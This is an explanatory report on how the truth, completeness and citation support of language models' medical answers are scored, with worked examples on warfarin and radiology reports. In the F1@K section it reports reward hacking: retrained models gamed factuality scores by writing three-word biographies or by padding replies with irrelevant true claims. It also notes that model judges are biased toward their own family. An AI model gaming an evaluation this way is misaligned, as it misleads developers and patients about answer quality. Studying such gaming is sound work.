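# Measuring whether language models' scientific and clinical answers are true, complete and verifiable

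## What true, complete and verifiable mean, and how a measure is tested

Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, now write a lot of medical and scientific text. Patients ask them about symptoms and drugs, clinicians use them to draft discharge summaries and replies to messages, and researchers use them to find answers in the literature. Free text like this is hard to grade because two sound answers to the same question may have almost no phrases in common, and a single wrong word can turn good advice into bad.

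The older way to score a model's answer or summary is to count the short word sequences it shares with a reference written by a person. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, point out that these counts can penalise a correct answer for its wording. Scores that compare numerical representations of meaning handle paraphrase better, but they can miss a negation or a changed number. A high score of either kind does not show that the text is true, complete or supported by its sources. Researchers have built separate measures for those properties, and the measures themselves need testing.

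### Four properties that come apart

Most of the newer measures start by splitting an answer into claims, which are single statements that a grader can check one at a time. A claim is true if it agrees with the best current evidence, regardless of what any one document says. It has source support if a given document or patient record backs it. The answer as a whole is complete if it contains what its user needs, judged against a stated list or standard. Any needed fact or action that it lacks is an omission. An answer is verifiable if a reader can confirm its claims from the sources it gives, so those sources must exist, be possible to open, and support the claims they are cited for.

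A claim can be true and have no source. As Liu, Zhang and Liang argued in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), even "The Pope is Catholic" needs a citation, because what is obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another. They took the term "verifiability" from Wikipedia's content policy.

A source can also fully support a claim that is wrong, if the source itself is wrong or out of date. The NHS's *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements*, a page of advice for patients in Britain, lists its last review as April 2022 and its next as due in April 2025. An answer could repeat the page word for word and earn full marks for source support, but only newer evidence can show whether the advice still holds. The score also depends on what counts as the source. Graders for *MedCite* (2025), a study of citations in medical answers, read only the abstract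 of each cited article, so a claim gets no credit if its evidence appears only later in the article.

An answer can also be accurate but incomplete. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, give the example of a reply that correctly describes a drug's benefits but omits a dangerous interaction with another drug. Nothing in the text signals the omission, so the patient has no reason to look elsewhere.

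### One answer, five scores

Take a constructed case. A patient on warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, asks which painkiller is safe. The answer makes three claims.

| Claim in the answer | True? | Cited? | Does the cited page support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol is the usual choice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding | Yes | Yes | No, the page does not say so |
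| Painkiller doses of aspirin are safe | No | No | No page to check |

The verdicts on truth follow current guidance. According to *Bleeding tendencies*, a page from the Scottish Dental Clinical Effectiveness Programme (SDCEP), paracetamol is safer for people on anticoagulants than aspirin or other anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, because it doesn't affect platelets or cause bleeding in the stomach. Prescribers should avoid combining these anti-inflammatory painkillers with warfarin where possible. SDCEP's *Drug Prescribing For Dentistry* states that the programme's website matches the March to September 2026 edition of the British National Formulary, the standard British reference on medicines.

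Suppose that experts have also listed four required facts, the things a good answer must contain:

- paracetamol is safe to take with warfarin;
- more than four 500 mg tablets in 24 hours, for longer than a few days, may slow clotting and bring a risk of bleeding;
- ibuprofen increases the chance of bleeding;
- aspirin increases it too.

The NHS advice includes all four facts, and Patient.info's *Can I take Warfarin and Paracetamol together?* (2026) repeats the warning about regular or high doses of paracetamol. The answer covers paracetamol's safety and ibuprofen, but it omits the paracetamol limit and states the opposite of the truth about aspirin.

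| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | true claims ÷ claims made | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Recall | required facts covered ÷ required facts | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.57 |
| Citation precision | citations that support their claim ÷ citations given | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Citation recall | claims their citations fully support ÷ claims made | 1/3 = 0.33 |

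F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It is closer to the lower of the two, so a system cannot get a high F1 by doing very well on one and badly on the other. Citation recall is the share of an answer's claims that its citations support. Despite its name, it does not measure completeness, because a one-sentence answer with one good citation scores 1.

Deleting the sentence about aspirin raises precision to 2/2, F1 to 0.67 and citation recall to 1/2, but leaves recall at 2/4. The answer is better because every claim in it is now true, but the patient still has no warning about aspirin or the paracetamol limit. The formulas also give every claim and every fact equal weight, so a false claim about aspirin lowers precision by as much as a false claim about the colour of the tablets.

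### Complete by whose standard?

The recall of 2/4 depends on which four items someone chose to list. DeLucia and colleagues describe three standards of completeness in use. Some evaluations check how much of a reference answer's content the new answer contains, though reference answers are rarely available outside test sets. Others check whether the answer addresses every part of the patient's question. DeLucia and colleagues themselves use a standard based on harm, counting an answer as incomplete if it leaves out information and the omission could lead the patient to an unsafe decision or delay care they need.

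Without the sentence about aspirin, the warfarin answer is complete by two of these standards and incomplete by the third. It covers every part of the question, because the patient asked only which painkiller is safe and the answer names one. It also covers everything in a reference answer that mentions only paracetamol and ibuprofen. It fails the standard of harm, because a patient who reads it could take aspirin, or take full doses of paracetamol for weeks.

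A completeness score should also reflect the harm an omission could cause, not just the share of items covered. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of grading schemes, concludes from several recent evaluations that omissions are more common than false statements and clinically more dangerous. In one of those evaluations, models did well on low-stakes administrative and communication items but often left out emergency escalation or warnings about unsuitable treatments, and a checklist that weighted all items equally hid these omissions. The review proposes capping the score at a set level when a safety-critical item is missing, however many minor items the answer covers.

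### When a citation supports half a claim

Real citations, unlike those in the warfarin example, often support only part of a claim, and scoring rules differ on when to count them. Liu and colleagues count a partly supporting citation only if the claim's citations together support it in full and none does so alone. In their example, a sentence says that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one source for each half, so both citations count. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) requires only that the citations together support the claim, so a partly supporting citation counts even if another source would have been enough by itself.

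A citation that partly supports a sentence can instead get half marks. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports on a shared test of systems that search a document collection and then write an answer from what they find. TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, is a long-running evaluation programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the paper's worked example, one sentence has a citation that partly supports it, another has one that fully supports it, and a third has no citation. Weighted precision is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 and weighted recall is (0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.5. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, the same sentences get 1/2 and 1/3, the same scores as the warfarin answer. TREC's assessors also checked only the first document cited for each sentence, so a good second citation did not count.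 Citation scores from two evaluations are therefore comparable only if both use the same scoring and checking rules.

Both basic measures are still in use. *Wyvern* (2026), a system for writing reports with sources, computes them with a natural language inference model (a classifier that decides whether one text supports another) instead of human graders. Readers' impressions are a poor substitute for these measures. When Liu and colleagues had people rate four search engines in 2023, the responses that seemed more helpful were often the ones with inaccurate citations.

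### Testing a measure against experts

All these formulas require someone to decide whether a claim is true, a fact is present or a citation is adequate. Experts are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a model judge, which is a language model prompted to grade another model's text. McKinney and colleagues advise keeping the same judge throughout a study and choosing it from a different family than the models under test, since models can be strongly biased toward output from their own family. They also recommend having people regrade a sample and comparing the judge's agreement with them to the agreement between two people.

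The obvious way to test an automatic measure is to compare its results with experts' judgments of the same answers. When the measure gives scores and the experts label each answer good or bad, the usual statistic is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen good answer scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. For example, if two good answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two bad ones score 0.7 and 0.3, three of the four good-bad pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect measure gives 1. DeLucia and colleagues asked model judges to tell complete medical answers from incomplete ones, and the judges' AUROCs were between 0.49 and 0.66. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show where to set the pass mark.

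When both sides give verdicts, the share of cases on which they agree is misleading if one verdict is rare. In an example from McKinney and colleagues, a condition appears in 5% of notes, so a model that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time but misses every patient who has the condition.

Chance-corrected agreement is meant to deal with this. Cohen's kappa, the commonest version, is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement),

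where chance agreement is what two graders would reach if each handed out verdicts at random, at their usual rates. Suppose two physicians grade 100 answers. Each passes 95 and fails 5, but they never fail the same one. They agree on 90 answers out of 100. By chance they would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905 of them, so kappa is (0.900 − 0.905)/0.095, or about −0.05. Agreement is 90%, and kappa puts it slightly below chance.

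This happened with *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla. Its two raters each marked "agree" on 95% of the pairs they checked, and their raw agreement was 0.904, but their kappa was −0.011. Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox, and many medical evaluations, including *LiveMedBench* (2026), report Gwet's AC1 coefficient instead of kappa. With two categories, AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of passes. For the two physicians above, this gives 0.095 rather than kappa's 0.905, so their AC1 is 0.89, and the AC1 for the *BanTMedQA* raters is 0.894.

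It would be wrong to read the higher number as the corrected one. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), a paper on reliability statistics, passes on a warning from earlier work that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the model of chance and does not repair the same quantity. And the low kappa carries real information here. The *BanTMedQA* figures imply that both raters objected to the same pair only about twice in a thousand. They agree that most of the material is fine; there is almost no evidence that they can agree on what is bad, which for a safety measure is the part that counts. (The dataset's makers do not claim otherwise, and they kept only pairs that both raters endorsed.)

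### Planting errors

A planted-error test can show what affects a measure's score, which agreement figures do not. The tester takes a good answer, makes one known change and checks whether the score falls. On the warfarin question, changing "raises the risk of bleeding" to "lowers the risk" should reduce the score for truth. Removing the warning about paracetamol doses should reduce the score for completeness, and pointing a citation to a page about another drug should reduce the score for source support. If the score drops just as far when the tester rewords a sentence without changing its meaning, the measure is sensitive to wording.

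Gupta, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2026) ran a simple, related test for *BioACE*, a set of automatic measures from the US National Library of Medicine. They scored answer sentences against the documents that support them and against text from a different question, then counted how often the supporting document scored higher. Cosine similarity, which compares texts as numerical vectors, did better by this count than a natural language inference model. But one of the similarity models also gave high scores to the mismatched pairs, so such a score can identify the better of two texts without showing that the other is a poor match.

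Text from another question is also an easy error to catch. Clinically important errors can be much smaller, such as a missing "not" or a dose wrong by a factor of ten. A planted-error test also covers only the errors that somebody thought to plant.

### Ranking systems and certifying an answer

A rough measure is enough for a developer who wants to know whether a new version of a system is better than the old one. Gupta and colleagues write that automatic scores for this purpose need only agree with the direction of human judgments, whereas real-life use requires confidence in each answer. A common test of a measure is therefore to rank a set of systems by it, have experts rank the same systems, and compare the two rankings. Kendall's tau, a standard statistic for this, is 1 if the rankings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

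Upadhyay and colleagues found high tau values between automatic and human scores for whole systems, both for coverage of required facts and for citation support, but the scores agreed less closely on single questions. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025), which tests automatic extraction and matching of required facts ("nuggets"), also found strong agreement on the order of systems, but an average tau of only 0.49 within a question when models did both the extraction and the matching. The paper calls the framework "inadequate for fine-grained debugging of individual answers". *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) confirms the finding with a newer method and suggests that it arises because any two annotators, human or machine, will pick somewhat different facts as central to a question.

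Averaging explains how both results can hold. Suppose a measure is typically off by 0.2 on a single answer, at random and in either direction. Its average over 100 questions is off by only about 0.02, which is small enough to separate a system that deserves 0.6 from one that deserves 0.7, but the score of any one answer is still typically off by 0.2. A constant error doesn't change a ranking, because it moves every system's score equally. Something similar happened at TREC, where the model GPT-4.1 gave higher marks than the human assessors to all twenty systems that both graded, using the same questions and lists of required facts. The order of the systems held up well, but the assessors' top system got 0.48 from the model and 0.39 from the assessors. A hospital with a pass mark of 0.45 would have accepted that system on the model's marks and rejected it on the assessors'.

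A good average score across other people's questions doesn't protect a patient on warfarin who reads one answer with harmful advice about aspirin. To use a measure to certify single answers, we need evidence of how often it passes answers that an expert would fail, and how much harm those answers could do.

Fairly accurate labels on single items do not guarantee a good ranking of systems either. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, the best model labelled citations as supporting or not with an F1 of 76 to 79 out of 100. But when they used automatic labels to rank thirty systems by the share of citations that supported their sentences, the rank correlation with the experts' order was only 0.38 to 0.58, compared with 0.82 to 0.91 for their measure of required facts. A likely reason is that most citations in the data did support their sentences, so a labeller that marks nearly every citation as supporting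 can get a decent F1 while barely distinguishing systems that cite well from those that cite badly.

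## Word-overlap scores on clinical summaries and radiology reports

ROUGE and BLEU, the two most common word-overlap scores, compare a model's text with a reference text by counting shared n-grams (runs of n consecutive words). ROUGE mainly measures recall. ROUGE-1 recall is the share of the reference's single words that also appear in the model's text, and ROUGE-2 recall is the same for pairs of consecutive words. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Papers often report F1 versions, which combine recall with precision. BLEU is based on precision, the share of the model's n-grams that appear in the reference. The usual version, BLEU-4, takes the geometric mean of the precisions for runs of one to four words and lowers the score if the model's text is shorter than the reference.

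Suppose the reference is "Take one 500 mg tablet every six hours". One model copies it but changes 500 to 5000, while another gives the correct dose in different words.

| Score | "Take one 5000 mg tablet every six hours" | "Use 500 mg four times a day" |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 recall | 7/8 = 0.88 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| ROUGE-2 recall | 5/7 = 0.71 | 1/7 = 0.14 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 7/8 = 0.88 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
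| BLEU-4 | 0.59 | 0 |

The version with the tenfold overdose scores higher in every row. The dose is one of eight words, so getting it wrong lowers the ROUGE-1 score by an eighth, the same as writing "pill" for "tablet".

BERTScore compares words by meaning instead of spelling. A language model, BERT, turns each word in its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the embeddings of words with similar uses. The score matches each word with its nearest counterpart in the other text, averages the similarities in each direction and combines the two averages as an F1. The paraphrase scores higher than it does on word overlap because "use" and "take" have similar embeddings. But 500 and 5000 are both numbers in front of "mg", so their embeddings are probably close too, and the text with the overdose loses few points. McKinney and colleagues add that both kinds of score were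 developed for shorter, more constrained texts and are often inadequate for the long outputs of today's models.

### Against expert judgement of medical summaries

*Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2023) tested these scores on systems that read the abstracts of medical studies and write the conclusion of a review. Two annotators with biomedical training compared nearly 600 summaries from six systems with the original conclusions from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. They rated each summary's fluency and checked whether it matched the original conclusion on the patients, treatment and outcome, the direction of the effect, and the strength of the claim. ROUGE's correlations with these judgements ranged from −0.035 to 0.007, and BERTScore's from −0.033 to 0.036.

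Those correlations are effectively zero, even though the annotators were judging agreement with the same reference that the scores used. Overlap therefore failed even as a measure of agreement with the reference, which is easier to measure than truth. Noise in the human labels explains only some of this. The annotators' kappa was just 0.33 for patients and 0.24 for outcomes, but a score that Wang and colleagues built reached a correlation of 0.358 against the same labels. Their score extracts the phrases for patients, treatments and outcomes and counts how many of the reference's phrases the summary matches.

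The metrics were no better at ranking whole systems. One system, SciSpace, came second on ROUGE and first on BERTScore, but last for fluency, for agreement on patients, treatments and outcomes, and in the combined preferences of five raters. The systems also often used stock phrases such as "there is insufficient evidence to support the use", and some seven-word sequences appeared in up to 70% of a system's summaries. Such phrases share words with many Cochrane conclusions, whether or not they fit the review being summarized.

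Tang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization*, ran a smaller study with more specialised judges. Six experts, one for each clinical field, read four-sentence summaries of 53 Cochrane abstracts. GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT each wrote one set from the objectives and main results, and ChatGPT wrote a third from the whole abstract except its conclusions. All three sets had similar scores on ROUGE-L, BLEU and METEOR (a relative of ROUGE that also credits synonyms and shared word stems). But the experts found factual inconsistencies in fewer than 10% of the summaries ChatGPT wrote from the objectives and main results, significantly fewer than in the other two sets, and they picked that set's summary as a favourite about half the time. Three sets are too few for a meaningful correlation, but they show that summaries with similar overlap scores can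 differ in ways that matter to experts.

*Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization* (2025), a later study of the same kind of task, again found limited agreement between automatic scores and human ratings. GPT-4's ratings agreed more closely with the human ones when it had the papers' abstracts to check against, with correlations of 0.63 for coverage and 0.55 for factuality.

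The models in the 2023 studies are long obsolete, but hospitals still use the same scoring formulas. In *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*, Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026) had six small open models summarise 40 discharge letters at Lausanne University Hospital. They concluded that quality was low, based on a best ROUGE score of 0.169 after a penalty. They may be right, but the score isn't enough to show it, because a sound summary in different words can also score 0.169, as the dose example shows.

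### Six models in a radiology department

One recent result is kinder to overlap. Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge*, had six open models summarise the Russian-language records of 30 patients for the radiologist who would read their abdominal CT scans. Each of the 180 summaries went to a group of three radiologists, who agreed on marks for it. The averages include these:

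| Model | Completeness (1–5) | ROUGE-1 | METEOR | Added information (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.93 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 3.87 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.70 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.17 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.57 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.30 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.60 |

ROUGE-1 and completeness rank the models in nearly the same order, with only first and third place swapped, although Borisov and colleagues call automatic metrics poorly applicable to their task. Calculated from these averages, Spearman's rank correlation with completeness is about 0.77 for ROUGE-1 and 0.94 for METEOR, on a scale from −1 to 1 like that of Kendall's tau.

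Six models are too few to support a firm conclusion. If the two rankings were unrelated, a rank correlation of 0.77 or higher would still occur by chance about one time in twenty. The full table has 30 pairings of an automatic score with an expert criterion, so a few high correlations are likely by chance. For Wang and colleagues' six systems, the same calculation gives −0.66 between ROUGE and agreement on patients, treatments and outcomes.

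Summary length could also explain the match. No ideal summaries existed for these patients, so the team compared each summary with the patient's record, which was between 2,000 and 4,600 words long. A summary that includes more of such a long record shares more words with it, so a higher overlap score could reflect completeness or just length.

The last column suggests that ROUGE-1 may also track unsupported information. By the study's stated coding, a 1 there means that a summary contains information absent from the record. The ROUGE-1 order matches that column even better, at about 0.90, and the model with the highest ROUGE-1 would have added unsupported information in 90% of its summaries. However, the study's other scales all run from bad to good. If the experts marked this one the same way, 90% would be the share of summaries without unsupported information, and the match would count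 in ROUGE-1's favour. Under either reading, we can't tell from averages over 30 patients whether ROUGE-1 would identify an individual patient's bad summary.

### Matching findings instead of words

Radiology reports lend themselves to a different approach, because most of their content is a list of findings, each with a place and often a size. RadGraph is a model that turns a report into a graph. Its entities are body parts and observations, with a label for whether each observation is present, absent or uncertain, and its relations link them, for example an observation to its location. RadGraph F1 compares the graph of the model's report with the graph of the radiologist's. In the form that *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) uses,

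RadGraph F1 = (entity F1 + relation F1) ÷ 2.

Suppose a reference contains only "small right pleural effusion" (fluid around the right lung), and a model's report puts the fluid on the left. In a simplified graph, each phrase has four entities and three relations: "small" describes the effusion, "right" or "left" describes the pleural space, and the effusion is in that space. The two graphs share three of the four entities and two of the three relations, so the score is (0.75 + 0.67)/2 = 0.71.

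This improves on counting words. Filler words no longer matter, and "no effusion" does not match "effusion", because the labels differ. But a report that describes the wrong lung still scores 0.71. Papers also use several variants of the score, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, uses a variant with partial credit.

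### Counting clinically significant errors

Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, went a step further and had a language model look for mistakes. They trained a model of about seven billion parameters on 100,000 pairs of reports that GPT-4 had already annotated. It reads the reference and the candidate together, counts the findings that match, and lists errors of six kinds:

- a finding that the reference does not contain;
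- a missing finding;
- a wrong location;
- a wrong severity;
- a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference does not make;
- a missing comparison with an earlier scan.

It also labels each error as clinically significant or not, where significant means that the error could change a clinical decision. The score is

GREEN = matched findings ÷ (matched findings + clinically significant errors),

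or 0 if nothing matches. A report with four matched findings, one invented finding and one missed finding scores 4/6 = 0.67, provided that both errors are significant. The report with the effusion on the wrong side scores 0 if the model logs the side as a significant error and not as a match.

This formula weighs all significant errors equally, so missing a collapsed lung lowers the score no more than missing a moderate effusion. A newer metric, *CRIMSON* (2026), weights errors by severity and accounts for the patient's context. It was the only metric to rank reports correctly in all 30 cases of a test of radiologists' judgement, although its developers wrote the test. GREEN also has a weakness as a training target. According to *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026), in one project it rewarded reports that were up to 2.5 times longer, mostly because of repetition.

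### Radiologists' error counts

The standard test for these metrics is ReXVal, a set of 50 chest X-ray studies. Each study has the radiologist's report and four candidate reports, and six board-certified radiologists counted the errors in every candidate, using the six categories above. Ostmeier and colleagues compared metrics with the radiologists' total error counts and found a Kendall's tau of 0.63 for the GREEN ratio, compared with 0.81 between radiologists. A plain count of the errors that GREEN's model lists reached 0.79. This makes sense because the radiologists also counted errors, whereas the ratio also depends on how many findings match.

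The same comparison gave the graph-based RadGraph F1 0.57 and ROUGE-L 0.56. *RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp et al., 2026) traces this similarity to report length. Longer reports have more room for errors, and across ReXVal report length alone correlates with the error count at 0.546, so a metric can look good by separating long reports from short ones. The paper removes this effect by comparing only reports on the same X-ray and measuring how often each metric gives the better score to the report with fewer false or missing findings. ROUGE-L was right 50.2% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 65.3% for RadGraph F1 and 73.9% for GREEN.

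*RadOT-Eval* (2026) reports a similar shortcut in another set of 100 report pairs. A count taken from the reference report alone had a Spearman correlation of 0.474 with the total number of errors radiologists found. RadGraph F1 (0.285) and BLEU-4 (0.108) had weaker correlations, and GREEN was not far ahead at 0.570.

Corbière and colleagues published the broadest recent comparison in September 2026. Their metric, RadMatch, extracts the findings from both reports, matches them, grades the differences and counts the significant errors. The table shows their tau values beside the same-X-ray results from Schwartz and colleagues. RadEvalExpert contains 624 reports by three report-writing models, and MetricEval-BodyCT contains 300 versions of chest and abdominal CT reports in which a language model planted errors. On both sets, tau measures how closely a metric's scores track the number of significant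 errors.

| Metric | ReXVal, all reports (tau) | ReXVal, same X-ray (% ranked correctly) | RadEvalExpert (tau) | MetricEval-BodyCT (tau) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.35 | 45.1 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 50.2 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 57.5 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 65.3 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 73.9 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 76.9 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
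| RadMatch | 0.79 | – | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Between radiologists | 0.81 | – | – | 0.40 |

Overlap scores and RadGraph F1 have almost no relation to significant errors on the two harder sets. GREEN does a little better, but its agreement of 0.18 and 0.16 is far below the 0.63 in its original test. Developers who chose GREEN for its ReXVal result are unlikely to see similar agreement on CT reports or on the output of current models.

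RadMatch's lead should be discounted somewhat, because its developers also built the CT benchmark and because its advantage over CRIMSON on RadEvalExpert shrank from 0.27 to 0.10 when they compared only reports on the same study. The same language model did about as well (0.81 on ReXVal and 0.42 on the CT set) when they simply asked it for the number of significant errors, so the elaborate matching doesn't explain the high agreement. The advantage of the longer procedure is that a radiologist can inspect each error it counts. In an audit of 60 studies, radiologists confirmed 93.6% of the errors RadMatch had counted, but they judged only 75 of the 100 it had called significant to be significant.

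People also find it hard to judge which errors are significant. On the CT reports, agreement between two radiologists was 0.69 for the total number of errors but only 0.40 for the number of significant ones. The planted errors were all meant to be significant, yet the radiologists labeled just 29% of the errors they logged as significant. *RadSEM* (2026) notes that even total counts vary with how finely graders divide a report, since a missed "bilateral effusions" could be one error or two. A tau of 0.45 against human counts this variable may be close to the best that any metric can do, but it does not prove that the metric finds the errors that harm patients.

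### Where overlap still has a use

Overlap scores take little time and computing power, and they give the same result every time. Ostmeier and colleagues timed ROUGE at about 0.015 seconds per report and GREEN at 3.75 seconds on a high-end graphics processor, or about one second when reports were processed in batches. A developer who reruns a fixed set of cases after every software change can use ROUGE to detect changes in the output. If the score drops suddenly, the output has changed and a person should look at it.

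The choice of score matters even for that. Schwartz and colleagues checked how often a report with no findings at all would outscore a real one from the report-writing model MAIRA-2. With BLEU-4 this happened in 1% of 150 studies, but with BERTScore it happened in 90.7%. An alarm that ran on BERTScore could miss a system that had stopped reporting anything. (CRIMSON, one of the best metrics in the table above, favoured the empty report in 54.7% of studies.)

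Shared word sequences are also good evidence of copying. Wang and colleagues used them to trace their six systems' stock phrases back to the training data, and Tang and colleagues to show that models copied more of the source's wording than human authors did. For judging quality, it is sensible to report overlap beside an expert review, as *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery* (2026) does for summaries of hospital stays, and to give the experts' verdict more weight.

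### When the reference is wrong

Like ROUGE, RadGraph F1, GREEN and RadMatch measure agreement with a reference, and the reference can be wrong. If someone had typed 5000 mg into the reference in the dose example, the overdose would score 8/8 and the correct instruction 7/8. Clinicians make such slips in real notes. Reference summaries can also contain unsupported statements, which Tang and colleagues' experts found in 28% of the human-written Cochrane conclusions. That figure is probably too high, because the experts checked the conclusions only against the abstracts, and in at least one case the full review contained the missing detail.

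If the radiologist's reference report omits a real finding and the model includes it, the metric counts the finding as invented, a problem that Corbière and colleagues acknowledge for their own counts. If the model omits it too, comparing the two texts can't reveal the gap. A score that is highest when the two texts are identical also can't rank the model's text above the reference, even when experts prefer it. In Tang and colleagues' study, experts chose the summary ChatGPT wrote from the main results as a favourite about half the time, and the human conclusion used as the reference 34% of the time.

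Schwartz and colleagues designed RadRef to score reports without a reference report. A model estimates from the X-ray how likely each of 69 findings is. A report scores higher when its claims fit those estimates, and findings relevant to the reason for the scan count more. RadRef correctly ranked 73.1% of pairs of reports on the same X-ray, about as well as GREEN, and it can detect a finding that both the radiologist and the report-writing model missed. But it replaces a radiologist's possible errors with those of the model that reads the image. With a smaller version of that model, agreement fell to 43.3%, which is worse than chance.

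## Checking an answer claim by claim: from FActScore to MedScore

Most questions people ask a chatbot have no reference answer. Claim-by-claim checking doesn't need one. It searches for evidence on each statement in an answer separately and reports the share of statements that the evidence supports. Language models do most of the checking. Suppose a chatbot writes: "Sorry to hear about your knee. Ibuprofen isn't a good idea with warfarin. It raises the risk of bleeding." A typical check of this answer has six steps.

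1. Split the answer into claims. Here each sentence gives one.
2. Make each claim stand alone, so that "It raises the risk of bleeding" becomes "Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin".
3. Drop what nobody could check, in this case the sympathy.
4. Retrieve evidence for each remaining claim, from a fixed collection of documents or a web search.
5. Give the claim and the evidence to a language model, which labels the claim as supported or unsupported.
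6. Divide the supported claims by all the claims checked. If the evidence backs both, the score is 2/2 = 1.

A mistake at an early step can affect the final score. If the second step doesn't replace "it" with the drug's name, the search won't include that name, and a true claim will probably count as unsupported. Researchers usually call the final score factual precision, although it measures whether a source supports the claims rather than whether they are true.

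### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Sewon Min and colleagues published FActScore in 2023 and tested it on biographies, with Wikipedia as the evidence. It splits each sentence into "atomic facts", each containing one piece of information. It also marks down answers with fewer than ten claims, so a model can't score 100% with one safe sentence. Splitting sentences this way suits biographies because a date of birth or the name of a university means much the same outside its sentence.

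In 2024, Google DeepMind released SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which extended the method to other topics. It uses Google searches instead of Wikipedia, rewrites vague references such as "he" or "the drug", and discards claims irrelevant to the question.

Also in 2024, Song, Kim and Iyyer objected in *VeriScore* that both measures treat every claim as verifiable, although much ordinary writing consists of opinions, anecdotes and suggestions. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, and it uses the neighbouring sentences as context, so it needs no separate rewriting step. Human evaluators found its claims more sensible than those of competing methods across eight kinds of long text. VeriScore has no relevance filter, because Song and colleagues thought that SAFE's filter removed too many claims worth checking.

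### F1@K and the reward for saying more

If precision is the only measure, a model can score well by saying little. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, with five published methods meant to make models more factual, and scored the results with VeriScore. After training with one of these methods, the model wrote biographies about three words long. They contained only 0.4 supported claims on average but had the highest precision in the comparison, 0.37.

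F1@K, which came in with SAFE, adds a recall term to prevent this. If S of an answer's T claims are supported, then

precision = S ÷ T,

recall at K = S ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1,

and F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two. K is the number of supported claims that earns full recall. With K = 20, the three-word biographies scored about 0.04, compared with 0.37 for the model before retraining.

The table works the formula for three constructed answers with K = 64.

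| Answer | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | Recall | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 40 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Same answer plus 24 true claims about the history of warfarin | 64 | 10 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Short answer with everything the patient needs | 8 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

Adding the history of warfarin raises the score from 0.70 to 0.93 without helping the patient, and the best of the three answers scores lowest. Unlike ordinary recall, the recall in F1@K uses no list of required facts and counts any true claim, even an irrelevant one.

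Models learn to exploit this when developers train them on such a score. One of the five methods rewarded supported claims, and Amatya and colleagues first ran it without the reward's relevance term. When they asked the resulting model for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, it replied that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do in general. The reply scored 0.93 for factuality. Restoring the relevance term made little difference because the term had so little weight. For every model that wrote at length, including the model before retraining, about two fifths of the biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims. Filtering out these claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general questions.

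F1@K also depends on the choice of K. The same set of biographies scored 0.44 with K = 5 and 0.33 with K = 29. Researchers often set K to the median number of claims among the models they are comparing, so adding one model whose answers contain many claims can lower the scores of all the others.

### Conditions, advice and hypotheticals

Medical answers are much harder to split than biographies. Take the sentence "If you take warfarin, avoid ibuprofen unless your doctor has prescribed it." A splitter that looks for the smallest pieces could produce these three:

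| Fragment | Problem |
|---|---|
| You take warfarin | No medical source can confirm this about the reader |
| You should avoid ibuprofen | Without its condition, this is wrong for many people |
| Your doctor has prescribed ibuprofen | The answer raised this only as a possibility |

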